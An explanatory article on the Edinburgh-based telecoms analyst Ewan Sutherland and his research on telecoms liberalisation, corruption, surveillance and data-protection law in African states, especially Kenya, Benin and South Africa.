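# Ewan Sutherland on telecoms regulation and AI governance in African states

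## Who is Ewan Sutherland and what does he work on?

Ewan Sutherland is an independent telecommunications policy analyst in Edinburgh who also holds a post at the LINK Centre, part of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He studies how governments license and supervise telephone companies, and much of his work is on African states. He has since moved into cybersecurity, data protection and state surveillance. He addresses AI mainly in an article on South Africa's policy for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR), the World Economic Forum's label for a wave of technologies that includes AI, robotics and the Internet of Things. Because he is primarily a telecoms scholar, his work offers readers interested in AI governance mostly indirect evidence, about how African governments have adopted rules for an earlier technology and how well they have enforced them.

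### Career and affiliations

Sutherland taught policy and business uses of information technology at British universities from the mid-1980s to 1999, by his own account in *Ewan Sutherland*, his author page on the internet policy website CircleID. He spent fifteen years as a full-time academic at Wolverhampton, Westminster, Stirling and Wales, finishing as a dean at Wales, according to the LINK Centre's *Ewan Sutherland*. From 1999 to 2005 he was Executive Director of the International Telecommunications Users Group in Brussels, which represented the business customers of telecoms firms. He has carried out assignments for governments, the World Bank's infoDev programme, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms) and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. He has also held visiting posts at Georgetown University in Washington, a telecoms graduate school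 in Addis Ababa and the University of Namur in Belgium.

His years with the users' group seem to have influenced his views. In June 2020 he gave a seminar to the South African parliamentary committee on communications, recorded in the People's Assembly's *Seminar on Spectrum Management* (2020). He told members that equipment manufacturers send many people to the world conference that divides up radio frequencies, while users, consumers and non-governmental organisations don't attend and have to rely on governments to speak for them.

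His title in Johannesburg is a little unclear. The LINK Centre lists him as "Associate Professor" at the top of its profile but calls him a Research Associate in the text. An older version of the page had "Research Associate" at the top. He signed articles in 2016 and 2017 as Visiting Adjunct Professor, and his byline on *Telecommunications in Belarus* (2022) is "Research Fellow". The centre also describes him as an independent analyst, so "Associate Professor" probably does not mean a full-time lecturing job.

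### From state monopoly to licensed competition

Most of his work on Africa starts from liberalisation, the opening of a former state monopoly to competing operators, usually through the sale of licences. After independence, African governments generally kept the state telephone providers they had inherited and did little to extend the fixed network. Sutherland (2016), in *China and Africa*, dates the change to roughly the start of this century, when governments accepted competition, private capital and mobile technology together. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed them to do so.

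Liberalisation splits up work that one state body used to do. Government writes the laws and sets policy. A regulatory authority, a public body meant to be independent of ministers and operators, issues licences and enforces the detailed rules. Private operators raise the money, build the networks and look for customers. Sutherland told the South African committee that this appeals to the state because the operators carry the risk. The drawback is that they also lobby and go to court.

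South Africa opened its telephone market early. The state provided the service until 1993, when the government brought in two mobile operators, Vodacom and MTN, on a model borrowed from Britain. A minister later decided that the market needed a third operator, and the government chose Cell C in 2000. A losing bidder sued and settled out of court. Telkom, the former monopoly, eventually launched its own mobile network. By 2020, neither Cell C nor Telkom had done much to reduce the lead of Vodacom and MTN.

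A few countries refused the model. Ethiopia kept its monopoly and in 2006 signed contracts worth $2.4 billion with three Chinese firms to build the network, with loans from Chinese development banks. In *China and Africa*, Sutherland reports that the government justified state ownership by the estimated $3.5 billion it drew from the operator to pay for other infrastructure, although relatively few Ethiopians had phones. (Ethiopia has since changed course: in 2021 it licensed a second operator, led by Kenya's Safaricom.)

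### Why a mobile licence is worth having

A mobile network needs its own bands of radio spectrum, and the international allocation of those bands leaves room for only a few operators in each country. A licence therefore gives access to a market that few competitors can enter. Operators could also build networks in stages and recover their money quickly, which made entry feasible even close to war zones. Prepaid service then let poorer customers control their spending, which expanded markets from a few thousand well-off subscribers to millions. In 2014 operators in sub-Saharan Africa invested $9 billion and collected $15 billion in taxes for governments, on top of licence and spectrum fees, so governments had a financial stake in the business too.

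African governments had held relatively few spectrum auctions by 2020, and Sutherland describes the assignment of frequencies as opaque, with lobbyists fighting over each licence and band. *The Internationalisation of the MTN Group across Africa and the Middle East* (Sutherland, 2016) follows one company through this process. From 1999, MTN looked abroad for new licences and for existing operators to buy. It took politically connected partners in Cameroon and Nigeria, and partnered with the ruling party in Rwanda. Sutherland writes that openings arose "almost at random", whenever a lender or an operator persuaded a government to liberalise. *The International Business of Mobile Telecommunications* (Sutherland, 2017), a conference paper given in Paisley, also discusses expansion across the continent.

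### How telephone licences lead to surveillance

These licences also led Sutherland to write about privacy, because a state can attach conditions to the licences it grants. MTN had to tap calls, collect metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and where) and block content for governments that Sutherland describes as more autocratic than democratic. These duties conflicted with the rights of its customers. On 18 February 2016, election day in Uganda, MTN's subsidiary there was under orders to cut off social media.

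SIM-card registration, which ties each phone number to a named person, is another link between the two subjects. Sutherland calls African regulatory authorities "almost obsessive" about it, and complains that the databases are inaccurate and that nobody has shown their use in criminal prosecutions. Such a register can still be powerful when combined with other tools. At the 2020 seminar he described IMSI-grabbers, fake base stations that collect the handset and SIM numbers of nearby phones. Whoever runs one in South Africa can match those numbers against the records kept under RICA, the country's 2002 law on intercepting communications and registering SIM cards, to identify the owners. He asked members of parliament who was overseeing the use of these devices.

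His *Digital Privacy in Africa* (2018) generalises the point. Governments promote the internet to encourage growth and digital public services, but its spread also produces data on customers, their locations and their transactions, which firms and states can link to other data and analyse. This subject is close to AI, but Sutherland has mostly not extended his argument that far. In the minutes of the parliamentary seminar, AI comes up only in passing, as one of the things that make 5G networks more complex than 4G.

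### How he works

He usually writes case studies of single countries, drawing on laws, court cases, regulatory decisions and press reports. He works country by country because, as he insists in *China and Africa*, the continent can't be treated as a single entity when its states differ in size, wealth, resources, peace and form of government. That article covers many countries, but its sources are typical of his work: company annual reports, a filing by the US securities regulator in a bribery case, the terms of Chinese bank loans, trade-press notices of new licences and a Human Rights Watch report on Ethiopian surveillance.

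This kind of work is good at establishing who received a licence, from whom and on what terms, but weaker at explaining causes. When a member of the South African committee asked why he was so critical of the regulator, ICASA, Sutherland pointed to how little difference the third and fourth operators had made. He suggested that ICASA might have lacked market data or the capacity to get it, or that the Electronic Communications Act of 2005 might have hindered it, in which case ICASA should have gone to Parliament. It is hard to tell from one country's history whether a weak regulator or a bad law was responsible, because both would have affected the same market at the same time. Lucienne Abrahams, the LINK Centre's director, who was running the session, said that the questions were difficult and that she did not think Sutherland was answering them satisfactorily.

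He is also careful with other people's numbers. Sutherland (2010), in *International mobile roaming in Africa*, noted that operators reported over 300 million mobile connections on the continent, about one for every three people. But many Africans carry several SIM cards, to get cheaper calls within each network or to cope with poor coverage, so he subtracted about 20%, leaving some 240 million users. Later estimates varied widely. To estimate the number of individual users, the research firm Informa divided reported subscriptions by 1.24 in 2010, while the operators' own association divided them by 2 in 2012.

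He used those figures against Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a separate organisation. The Feminist Internet Research Network's *Research ICT Africa (RIA)* describes it as an African think tank working to inform policy and regulation. Gillwald had said in 2013 that mobile phones were closing Africa's gap in voice and data. Sutherland replied that the voice figures counted SIM cards rather than people, and that most Africans still had no internet access. He concludes the same article by saying that Chinese manufacturers are helping to close the voice and data divides, so he accepts that the gaps are narrowing and disputes only by how much. He also uses Research ICT Africa's own price data to show that the cost of a basic prepaid package varied between countries by much more than differences in operating costs could explain.

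### Two borrowed ideas

To explain why similar policies turn out differently, Sutherland draws on two concepts from political science and economics.

One is institutional endowment, which means the courts, parliament, civil service and habits of government that a country has to work with when it makes policy. The idea is that a regulatory authority can only be as good as the institutions around it. *Role of institutional design in the conduct of infrastructure industry reforms* (2008), a review of telecoms reform in developing countries, supports this, finding that political accountability is a key determinant of how regulation performs. The Comoros, a small island state, are an example. After years of resisting competition, the government offered a second mobile licence and chose Telma, an operator from Madagascar. It then asked Madagascar for help with regulation. Sutherland calls this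 bizarre, and it does look odd to seek regulatory advice from the new entrant's home country, though a micro-state has few specialists of its own.

Sutherland also studies policy diffusion, the spread of laws and policies from one country to another by learning or copying. A government may take up a policy because it worked elsewhere, or because the politicians who adopt it stand to gain. In *Mrs Thatcher and her legacy*, Sutherland (2025) traces the spread of privatisation back to Britain, where Margaret Thatcher's government sold off British Telecom. Rich and poor countries alike then took up the policy. He argues that privatisation always came as a package with liberalisation, regulation and a larger role for finance, and that companies responded by getting better at lobbying and litigation.

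Although a legislature can copy a statute in a few months, it cannot copy the officials and judges who make it effective. In *China and Africa*, Sutherland writes that African telecoms rules derive largely from the European Union's, but that governments left out the market data, competition analyses, impact assessments and public consultations that the EU regards as essential. He concludes that "these are not regulatory states", because the means of holding anyone to account are weak or missing.

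Sutherland's own evidence limits this argument, because mobile phones spread quickly in countries with weak institutions, even in states at war, as operators copied business models from their neighbours and manufacturers supplied equipment on credit. If Sutherland is right, the damage from weak institutions lies in high prices, patchy quality and unsupervised surveillance, which are harder to measure than subscriber numbers.

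### His writing on Africa since 2011

Country studies of corruption and weak regulation run through this period. The other main works and talks are, in order:

- 2014: a working paper on two decades of telecoms reform in South Africa.
- February 2016: the MTN study, a shortened version of an article in the journal *Communicatio*.
- 2016: *China and Africa*, on Chinese equipment makers and the alternatives they offered to the World Bank's model.
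- April 2017: the Paisley paper on the international business of mobile telecommunications.
- 2017: Sutherland's *Governance of Cybersecurity*, a case study of South Africa.
- 2018: *Digital Privacy in Africa*, on data protection and surveillance across the continent.
- June 2019: Sutherland's *Law and Order in Africa*, a conference paper on the policing of social networks.
- June 2020: the parliamentary seminar on spectrum.

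His article on South Africa's 4IR policy came at the end of this series of papers. *China and Africa* and the cybersecurity study both appeared in The African Journal of Information and Communication, which has close ties to the LINK Centre. Sutherland has served on the journal's editorial advisory board.

His more recent publications deal mainly with Europe, so most of his writing on African markets describes the years before 2021. He followed the piece on Belarus with the Thatcher paper and *Critical junctures in United Kingdom telecommunications policy*, which RePEc, an economics catalogue, lists in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* for 2025. He is as critical of British ministers as of African ones. In *UK telecommunications policy under Conservative governments from 2010 to 2024*, he contrasts their talk of "world-class" networks with the country's slow adoption of fibre, and adds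 that the COVID inquiry showed ministers did not understand basic features of mobile phones.

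## How does he explain corruption and weak regulation in African telecoms?

Sutherland blames much of the corruption in African telecoms on how governments opened their markets. In *Corruption in telecommunications* (2012), he argues that the policies governments were offered "greatly increased the risks of corruption". Their advocates added no measures to make dealings transparent, or to prosecute those who pay bribes and, especially, those who take them. Liberalisation gave ministers licences, spectrum and shares in the old monopoly to hand out, just as these were becoming valuable.

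Politicians were already taking money before liberalisation. In *Bribery and corruption in telecommunications*, a study of Kenya, Sutherland (2015) describes how they took bribes on equipment for the state monopoly and found jobs there for supporters. The monopoly also deposited subscribers' money with finance houses owned by ministers, which lent it to the same ministers, who defaulted. Liberalisation therefore explains the new forms corruption took better than it explains why corruption existed.

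Few people had written about the subject. In *Indifference and the crime of corruption*, an editorial in the journal that published the 2012 article, Blackman (2012) recalled that nobody before Sutherland had sent him a paper on corruption, either at that journal or at the one he edited previously. Sutherland admitted there were no plausible estimates of the overall scale of bribery, so his general argument rests on individual cases.

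### Where the money can be taken

Kenya provides examples at every stage. In 2007 the government sold 51% of Telkom Kenya, the fixed-line operator, for $390 million to Orange of France and a little-known partner, Alcazar. The parties completed the sale on 21 December, six days before a general election and ten days before a new Privatization Act came into force. The president had signed the act in 2005, but the outgoing minister had delayed its start, so its transparency rules and appeals tribunal did not apply. On the day before the sale, the government took over Telkom Kenya's 60% stake in the mobile operator Safaricom, assuming some of Telkom Kenya's debts instead of paying cash. The records are so poor that Sutherland cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

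A licence award gives local partners a stake they can sell. Kencell won Kenya's second mobile licence with a bid of $55 million. Government policy limited its French shareholder, Vivendi, to 40%, but the government raised the limit almost immediately, and Vivendi bought another 20% from the Kenyan partner, Sameer. In effect, Sutherland writes, Vivendi paid Sameer for winning the licence. In May 2004 Sameer bought Vivendi's 60% for $230 million and two hours later sold it to the Dutch group Celtel for $250 million. The resale may have an ordinary commercial explanation, but it shows how much a well-placed local shareholder could earn without building anything.

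Auctions can reduce corruption but don't rule it out. In *Overview of corruption in the telecommunications sector*, written for Transparency International, Wickberg (2014) reports that contests judged on merit are more prone to corruption than auctions because they leave officials more discretion. Wickberg also cites Sutherland's finding that officials can manipulate an auction's fees, timetable and choice of winner.

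After getting its licence, Kencell needed network equipment worth an estimated $87 million. Vivendi told the manufacturer Alcatel that it would win the order if it hired an intermediary and added his $20 million fee to the price. The fee went to three banks in Mauritius. In return, the intermediary supplied reports on African telecoms, none of them about Kenya. US prosecutors found a "high probability" that most or all of the money reached Kenyan officials involved in awarding the licence. French prosecutors thought it was the capital Sameer's chairman needed for his share of the network. Under either theory, Kencell's customers would eventually have paid for it. The US authorities had removed many names from their documents, and Sutherland identified the companies.

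Government contracts offered similar opportunities for corruption. In 2002 Kenya signed deals with obscure finance companies for a satellite network linking nearly 1,000 post offices, allegedly at grossly inflated prices. Kenya stopped paying in 2004, lost in arbitration and foreign courts, and in 2014 announced that it would pay about $16 million to claimants whose owners it still could not identify.

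The regulatory authority might have intervened in some of this, but the Kenyan government controlled its budget and appointed senior civil servants to its board. The top Treasury official sat on the boards of both the authority and Safaricom. The government also tried to stop cuts in interconnection rates, the fees operators charge each other for completing calls, because lower rates would have encouraged Safaricom's customers to switch to a rival. Sutherland (2016) generalises from such cases in *The Independence of Telecommunication Regulators*, arguing that African heads of state keep most of the power, so operators make deals with them and leave the regulatory authority "for show". He told the South African news site TechCentral in March 2012 that he had yet to find a telecoms regulator that had uncovered a bribery case.

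### The hidden shareholder in Safaricom

His most detailed case concerns Mobitelea Ventures, a company whose owners remain unknown. In 2008 the Kenyan government floated a quarter of Safaricom on the Nairobi stock exchange. The preparations revealed that the British group Vodafone reported owning 35% of Safaricom, while Safaricom's records listed 40% under Vodafone Kenya Ltd. Mobitelea owned the other 5%, worth about $225 million at the time, through a holding in Vodafone Kenya.

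Sutherland reconstructs three transactions:

| Year | Transaction | Price | Mobitelea's indirect stake in Safaricom afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Mobitelea buys 25% of Vodafone Kenya | $10.5 million | 10% |
| 2003 | Vodafone Kenya buys back half of that holding | $11.2 million | 5% |
| 2009 | Vodafone Kenya buys back the rest | $33.6 million | 0% |

Mobitelea had thus recovered its full investment by 2003 and still held half its shares. It received $44.8 million in total, more than four times what it paid, plus an unknown amount in dividends.

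Vodafone justified the arrangement by saying that Mobitelea had given it "valued advice" about Kenya. A parliamentary committee found it odd that Vodafone rewarded this advice with a chance to invest, some time afterwards. It also found no written request from Vodafone to exceed the 30% limit on foreign shareholders, and concluded that the government had apparently raised the limit to accommodate Mobitelea. Vodafone Kenya had signed a confidentiality agreement and would name Mobitelea's owners only if a court ordered it to. A leaked 2004 report by the investigators Kroll Associates named a former minister of commerce, his son-in-law and a son of former President Moi, but the committee never confirmed this. Britain's Serious Fraud Office declined to investigate, citing a lack of resources.

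Sutherland suspects that this "may be the first recorded attempt to disguise bribes as an investment". The ownership ran through a chain of small British island jurisdictions, which he thinks was more elaborate than Kenya's weak controls required and was probably meant to get round the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. He infers this from the structure of the deal, and acknowledges that he could not practicably interview the principals, some of whom were hidden behind front companies. The last payment doesn't fit his theory especially well. By his own calculation, the remaining 5% had a market value of about $75 million in March 2009, and Vodafone paid less than half that. A price agreed years earlier or undisclosed further payments could explain the difference. The evidence of concealed ownership is much stronger than the evidence of a bribe.

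### What his remedies would have changed

His main remedy is for operators and their suppliers to publish their beneficial owners, the people who own or profit from a company, whatever name is on the register. The list would include every intermediary company and partner, and auditors would check it. Under such a rule, Kenyans could have learned in 2001 who ultimately owned a tenth of Safaricom, and Vodafone Kenya could not have promised to keep the owners' identities secret.

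He would also ban shell companies from holding licences, winning contracts or acting as partners. Mobitelea's owners would then have had to invest openly or find someone to hold the shares for them. The second option is a real risk, since the Indian group Essar reportedly satisfied Kenya's local-ownership rule by having a law firm hold 20% of its subsidiary while Essar kept full control.

A third proposal is to forbid share dealings after the state assigns a licence, contract or shareholding, perhaps for up to two years. This suits the two-hour resale of Kencell much better than the case of Mobitelea, where it would have done little because the company kept its first batch of shares for about two years and its second for about eight. Sutherland also wants governments to publish contracts, licences and spectrum holdings, and firms to report the true value of dividends and transactions, which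 would have shown how much Mobitelea made in total.

All of this depends on enforcement, which Kenya lacked. Companies already had to file documents, yet crucial paperwork on Safaricom's creation never reached the registrar, and nobody faced a penalty. A 2009 law set up a register of public officers' interests but kept it confidential, with a significant penalty for anyone who releases the data. A disclosure rule could easily fail in the same way if the officials who run it answer to the ministers it is meant to expose. This may be why Sutherland puts some faith in foreign law. He told TechCentral that the US Securities Exchange Act was the most effective instrument because it requires detailed reporting of company accounts, though he complained that people who receive bribes are seldom successfully prosecuted.

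### Benin and the evidence from American courts

An American prosecution is also central to Sutherland's earlier study, *Republic of Benin* (2011), which reviews ten years of legislation and regulatory decisions alongside US bribery cases. He finds that outside efforts to promote technology for development had produced very little progress in policy, law or regulation.

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Titan Corporation* (2005) describes the main case. Titan, a Californian company, was building a wireless telephone network for Benin's state telecoms office. In July 1999 it hired a business adviser to Benin's president as its agent. Six days later, with almost no equipment installed, the agent submitted an invoice for $399,919. Titan paid $400,000 into an account in the name of a relative of his.

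In December 2000 the agent and the head of the telecoms office demanded early payment of the "social payments" that Titan owed under its contract for sectors such as health and education. They wanted the money before the presidential election of March 2001. Titan agreed to pay about $2 million if the office raised the company's management fee from 5% to 20% of the value of the equipment. Its managers expected the increase to bring in more than $6 million. Titan paid the agent $2.1 million, roughly half of it in cash, and some of the money was spent on T-shirts with a message to vote for the president. He won, and the office raised the fee four days after the result. The news report *US company admits Benin bribery* says that Titan pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $28.5 million, and that the president himself was not accused of wrongdoing.

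The Titan case is better evidence than the Mobitelea case because the company confessed and the dates and sums are on record. But prosecutors could build the case only because Titan was subject to US law, so Sutherland's method will tend to miss bribes paid by firms with no American connection. Wickberg also cites Sutherland's study for the claim that Titan schemed with a minister to avoid customs duties, but the charging document is less clear on this. Titan's contract already required the telecoms office to help the company obtain exemption from duties, and the agent's invoices used "customs exoneration" as a false label for campaign money.

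He recommends broader reforms for Benin than for Kenya: a review of telecoms and corruption law, much stronger institutions and proper democratic accountability. He also complains that nobody considered how high licence fees affected customers. The Namibian reported that in 2007 the regulator suspended two operators and demanded a 500% fee increase, saying they had changed names and owners without permission. According to TradeArabia's *Benin hands Etisalat sole control of licence* (2007), the government gave the Gulf group Etisalat sole control of one of the licences, whose local co-owner could not pay its share. *A Patrimonial Regime with Multiple Oligarchs* (Bourguignon, Houssa and colleagues, 2023) also lists corruption and weak public management among the obstacles to Benin's long-run development.

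### Phones spread anyway

Nigeria is the hardest case for his argument. In *Bribery and corruption in telecommunications*, Sutherland (2018) draws on court cases and other material going back to the mid-1970s, and calls corruption there "pervasive and systemic". CIO's *Corruption charges spur Nigeria to probe sale of Nitel* reported that the sale of the state operator, Nitel, led to a presidential inquiry into alleged bribes and rigged bidding. Yet Sutherland also finds that two operators, one South African and one Nigerian, provided extensive access to mobile networks.

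Kenya had a similar boom, with Safaricom growing from 0.86 million subscribers in 2003 to 21.57 million in 2014. Sutherland judged that the money Kenyan politicians siphoned off was "not enormous", and that the benefits of mobile phones, mobile banking and the internet had probably outweighed it. He thought conflicts of interest and limited competition did substantially more harm. In a 2012 survey of poorer Kenyans, 95% had an active Safaricom SIM card, compared with 22% for its nearest rival.

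This brings him close to Alison Gillwald, whose connectivity figures he disputed. In *The Poverty of ICT Policy, Research, and Practice in Africa*, Gillwald (2010) argues that economic analysis alone cannot explain why African reform has been so uneven and so often resisted when regulated competition has succeeded elsewhere. Gillwald points instead to political context and to how state, market and sector institutions interact. This explanation doesn't depend on bribery, since a government that owns a large part of the leading operator has a financial reason to protect it even if every minister is honest. Sutherland adds an account of who profits and how they hide it, which matters for prosecutors, but his own conclusion about Kenya suggests that Gillwald's explanation accounts for more of the damage.

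Some statistical evidence supports his belief in accountability. In *Regulation and Corporate Corruption*, Berg, Jiang and Lin find that regulation which increases accountability and narrows information gaps tends to reduce illegal side-payments for telephone connections. But this finding about connection bribes may not apply to corruption involving presidents and licence deals.

His choice of countries is a further weakness. Sutherland (2016), in *The case study in telecommunications policy research*, observes that researchers in his field pick cases because they are interesting, and seldom to test a theory. He describes one alternative from management research, comparing very good and very bad performers. His own studies of corruption in Africa include no very good performer. Including Botswana, which Wickberg notes ranked as the world's 30th least corrupt country in 2013, might have helped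 separate the effects of bribery from those of poverty or small markets.

### Undersea cables and the limits of regulation

Sutherland doesn't always ask for more regulation. In *The regulation of undersea cables and landing stations*, Esselaar, Gillwald and Sutherland (2007) blamed high charges for international capacity for much of the cost of African telecoms. High prices kept demand low, so few customers shared the fixed costs, which kept prices high.

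Sutherland (2014), in *Undersea cables and landing stations around Africa*, revised this position. A surge of investment had ended the cable monopoly in West Africa and brought the first cables to East Africa. He concluded that earlier calls for rules requiring cable owners to open their facilities to rivals were no longer appropriate, and that regulators should analyse the remaining bottlenecks in more detail. More cables have been built since then. Munga (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, counts 77 cables landing in Africa, out of about 600 worldwide.

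Kenya shows why the second half of his advice matters. Several new cables cut wholesale costs there, but customers complained that retail prices did not fall. Sutherland argues that mobile and internet operators faced too little competition to have to pass on the savings. The bottleneck was now in these domestic markets, which the Kenyan authority was not measuring.

### Is China an alternative?

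A government might prefer to avoid liberalisation if it creates so many openings for corruption. In *China and Africa*, Sutherland identifies two alternatives in Chinese practice. At home, China split its state provider into three state-owned operators and told them to compete, and by early 2016 it had over 500 million 4G users. He calls this model, which China has not exported, surprisingly effective but impossible to replicate, because it relied on an enormous domestic market, decades of planning and carefully acquired skills in manufacturing and research.

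The version that reached Africa is outsourcing, in which a state keeps its monopoly and Chinese firms build the network and, if necessary, run it, as in Ethiopia. Sutherland says this preserves "at least the façade of state provision" and is probably closer to a concession. He criticises the IMF and the World Bank for failing to explore such options, and leaves open which model will perform best in the longer term.

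Outsourcing removes two of the openings for corruption that politicians used in Kenya, the licence contest and the need for a local partner. It does not address corruption in procurement and may increase the risk, since one government negotiates very large contracts with a few suppliers backed by Chinese state loans. Sutherland notes that an Algerian court convicted managers of ZTE, one of the main Chinese suppliers, of bribery. In China, a former head of one of the state operators received a death sentence for taking 7.46 million yuan in bribes.

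## What does he find wrong with cybercrime and data protection law?

Sutherland mainly complains that governments pass laws on cybercrime and personal data, then fail to staff, fund or supervise the bodies that should apply them. He also thinks the laws give the security services too much freedom. His detailed example is South Africa, which he examines in *Governance of Cybersecurity* (2017). The country is a hard test for an argument about weak institutions because it has a relatively sophisticated economy and a Constitutional Court that he describes as independent and powerful.

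### A slow policy with many owners

The Minister of Communications published a detailed draft cybersecurity policy in 2010. The Cabinet took two years to approve it as the National Cybersecurity Policy Framework. The government took another three years to publish the framework, and did so in only two of the eleven official languages. By then the Minister of State Security, who oversees the intelligence services, was in charge. Sutherland blames part of the delay on President Jacob Zuma, who kept moving the work between departments and replacing ministers.

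The framework involves six departments. State Security chairs the committee that sets priorities, Justice drafts the criminal law, and Defence prepares for cyberwarfare. The telecommunications department runs an information hub for business and the public, Trade and Industry looks after company law, and Public Service looks after the government's own systems. The departments barely coordinate their work. In 2017 the telecommunications department issued a strategy for online government services that did not mention the framework. An advisory council meant to coordinate the work had done very little.

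The cyber inspectorate is his clearest example of a law that nobody carried out. The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 provided for inspectors with powers to search and to seize content. Fifteen years later the government had issued no regulations for them and appointed none, and Parliament had not held an inquiry into why. Sutherland adds that nobody ever prosecuted the computer crimes in the Act's next chapter, but in 2003 a Pretoria court convicted an insurance company's employee under that chapter of unauthorised access to data (*S v Douvenga*).

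He attributes some of these problems to policy diffusion. The framework drew on texts from the EU, NATO and the United States, and he found little sign that officials had adapted them or asked whether South Africa had the skills to carry them out. When the Justice Department invited comments on a cybercrime bill in 2015, it published neither the comments nor an analysis of them. His evidence that turnover caused problems is stronger than his evidence that copying did. The delays coincide with changes of minister and department, but the article doesn't show that a policy developed in South Africa would have progressed faster.

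### Scoring laws on paper

International rankings can hide this kind of failure. In 2017 the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index placed South Africa in a middle group of "maturing" countries. Sutherland calls the index's title "disingenuous" because the index scores laws and policies on paper, which cannot predict how secure a country is in practice. On his reading, a country could earn credit for an inspectorate that has no inspectors. He would rather look at budgets, public campaigns and skills development. He also points out that the ITU's partners on the index included Egypt's regulator, which runs a system for inspecting the contents of internet traffic on behalf of a repressive government.

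The criticism is mostly fair. The index counts incident response teams and training schemes as well as statutes, but it mainly records whether these exist. Sutherland's alternative has a similar weakness, since a country can spend heavily on security and still be insecure. His case that South Africa lags behind advanced economies rests largely on late laws and idle committees. He gives a few figures on actual attacks, including an estimated cost of R5.8 billion in 2014, but doesn't use them to compare South Africa with the countries he says it trails.

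### Two decades to a data protection authority

South African courts have protected privacy since the 1950s, when a radio broadcaster won a case over the use of her photograph in an advertisement. The 1996 Constitution added an explicit right to privacy, including the privacy of communications. A data protection law goes further by setting rules for anyone who holds personal data, with an authority to enforce them, so that people don't have to rely on suing. South Africa took a long time to get one:

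| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The Law Reform Commission puts the subject on its work programme |
| 2003 and 2005 | The Commission publishes papers on privacy and data protection |
| 2009 | The government produces a bill |
| 2013 | The president signs the bill into law as POPIA |
| 2016 | The government appoints the head of the Information Regulator, the data protection authority |
| 2021 | The authority can enforce the Act in full |

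Writing before the last of these steps, Sutherland predicted that delivering a data protection authority would have taken two decades. He thought the Act might be fully working by late 2018, which turned out to be optimistic. In his view, the delay meant South Africa missed twenty years of lessons from enforcing a law. He also notes that the Act broadly matches European law for a commercial reason. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection, and South Africa wanted the EU's call-centre and outsourcing business.

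His strongest legal objection is to section 6 of POPIA, which lists the processing that the Act does not cover. Section 6(1)(c) excludes processing by or for a public body that involves national security, defence or public safety. Sutherland thinks this appears to leave the intelligence services completely unrestricted, apart from their constitutional duty to respect citizens' rights. Section 6(1)(d) excludes processing for the Cabinet. He calls this provision obscure, because the national security exemption already exists and the Act doesn't indicate what else the Cabinet might need to process. He argues that only the Constitutional Court could set the limits, and that someone would first have to bring a case.

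### Who supervises interception?

Under RICA, an agency that wants to intercept someone's calls must apply to a judge designated by the Minister of Justice. The Office for Interception Centres handles domestic interceptions and obtains call records for the intelligence services, prosecutors and the state's financial intelligence unit. The National Communications Centre monitors communications in bulk, including signals that enter or pass through the country.

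The designated judge is supposed to report every year but has done so only intermittently. The latest report Sutherland could find, for 2014–15, recorded 150 new applications from the police and 28 from the State Security Agency, and five refusals. He finds the number of interceptions remarkably low for a country with so much crime, and sees very little evidence that oversight is effective.

Low numbers could also mean that the agencies were restrained, so they are weak evidence on their own. But the judge's figures leave out some surveillance. Police can get call records through a magistrate under a different law, and the report did not mention IMSI-grabbers, the fake base stations that Sutherland later described to members of parliament. Parliament's intelligence committee considers the judge's reports in closed meetings and publishes no minutes. In 2014 Vodafone said that South African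 law prohibited it from publishing the scale of interception on its network. In its 2016 review of South Africa, the UN Human Rights Committee criticised RICA's low threshold for surveillance and its weak safeguards.

Sutherland is inconsistent about the legal status of the National Communications Centre. He lists it among the bodies that RICA created, but also reports that the government twice tried and failed to give it a legal basis, which proved to be the accurate account.

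### What South Africa has changed since 2017

POPIA's main provisions took effect in July 2020, and enforcement began in July 2021 after a one-year grace period. In July 2023 the Information Regulator issued its first fine, of R5 million, against the Department of Justice, which had failed to fix its security after a cyberattack. This largely answers Sutherland's complaint that South Africa had no working authority, though the exemptions in section 6 remain. The fine also shows that the authority will act against a government department, which many telecoms regulators in his studies would not do.

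The president signed the Cybercrimes Act in 2021, and most of it has been in force since December of that year. It created a modern set of offences, including unlawful access, cyber fraud and extortion, which addresses the criticism that the criminal law was out of date. The criticism about coordination remains unaddressed, because the bill Sutherland examined would have given the committee overseeing cybersecurity a basis in law, but Parliament removed the cybersecurity chapters before passing it.

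The courts changed surveillance law, roughly as he had expected. He predicted that non-governmental organisations would go to the Constitutional Court over IMSI-grabbers and the secrecy of surveillance policy, but amaBhungane, a non-profit centre for investigative journalism, challenged RICA itself after learning that the state had tapped one of its journalists' phones. In February 2021 the Court ruled parts of the Act unconstitutional, in particular because it did not adequately protect the designated judge's independence or require the state to tell people afterwards that it had intercepted their communications. It also held that no law authorised the National Communications Centre's bulk interception. The Court gave Parliament three years to amend RICA and wrote some temporary safeguards into the Act, including a duty to notify people after surveillance ends. No amended Act was in force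 by the deadline in February 2024.

The ruling confirms much of what Sutherland wrote about weak safeguards and shows that he had reason to rate the Court more highly than Parliament. Calandro finds in *South African Digital Sovereignty at the Crossroad of Securitization and Development* that the country's data protection and cybersecurity measures still do not always protect privacy, confidentiality or freedom of expression.

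### Many telecoms regulators, few data protection authorities

Sutherland extended the argument beyond South Africa in 2018. He published a general paper that year, *Cybersecurity: Governance of a New Technology*, but his African evidence is in *Digital Privacy in Africa*. He writes there that states had "enthusiastically" created telecoms regulatory authorities but had rarely created data protection authorities. They were also slow to write cybersecurity strategies and to set up centres that collect data on attacks.

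The contrast probably reflects incentives. A telecoms regulator helps a government sell licences and satisfy foreign lenders, while a data protection authority brings in little money and can restrict what the state does with its own files. Sutherland goes further in his 2019 paper on policing social networks, arguing that governments liked liberalisation partly because the new equipment included tools for interception and shutdowns. That may be part of the explanation, but governments also had obvious financial reasons to liberalise, and the two motives are hard to separate.

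In his 2018 paper, Sutherland says that secret police had acquired lawful-interception facilities, IMSI-catchers and malware that gives remote control of a device, and that neither parliaments nor courts oversaw any of these. This is too sweeping for the whole continent, since in his own South African study he describes a judge who approves interceptions and a parliamentary committee that reviews them, though poorly. Other scholars broadly support his criticism. Abdulrauf, writing on sub-Saharan Africa, argues that governments call surveillance "lawful" or "reasonable" in vague ways that people can rarely challenge, and that this undermines the rule of law as well as privacy.

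In the 2019 paper he says that a shortage of skills is almost the only restraint on the adoption of sophisticated surveillance tools. But he also advises South Africa to train many more people in cybersecurity, which could remove that restraint unless oversight improves as well.

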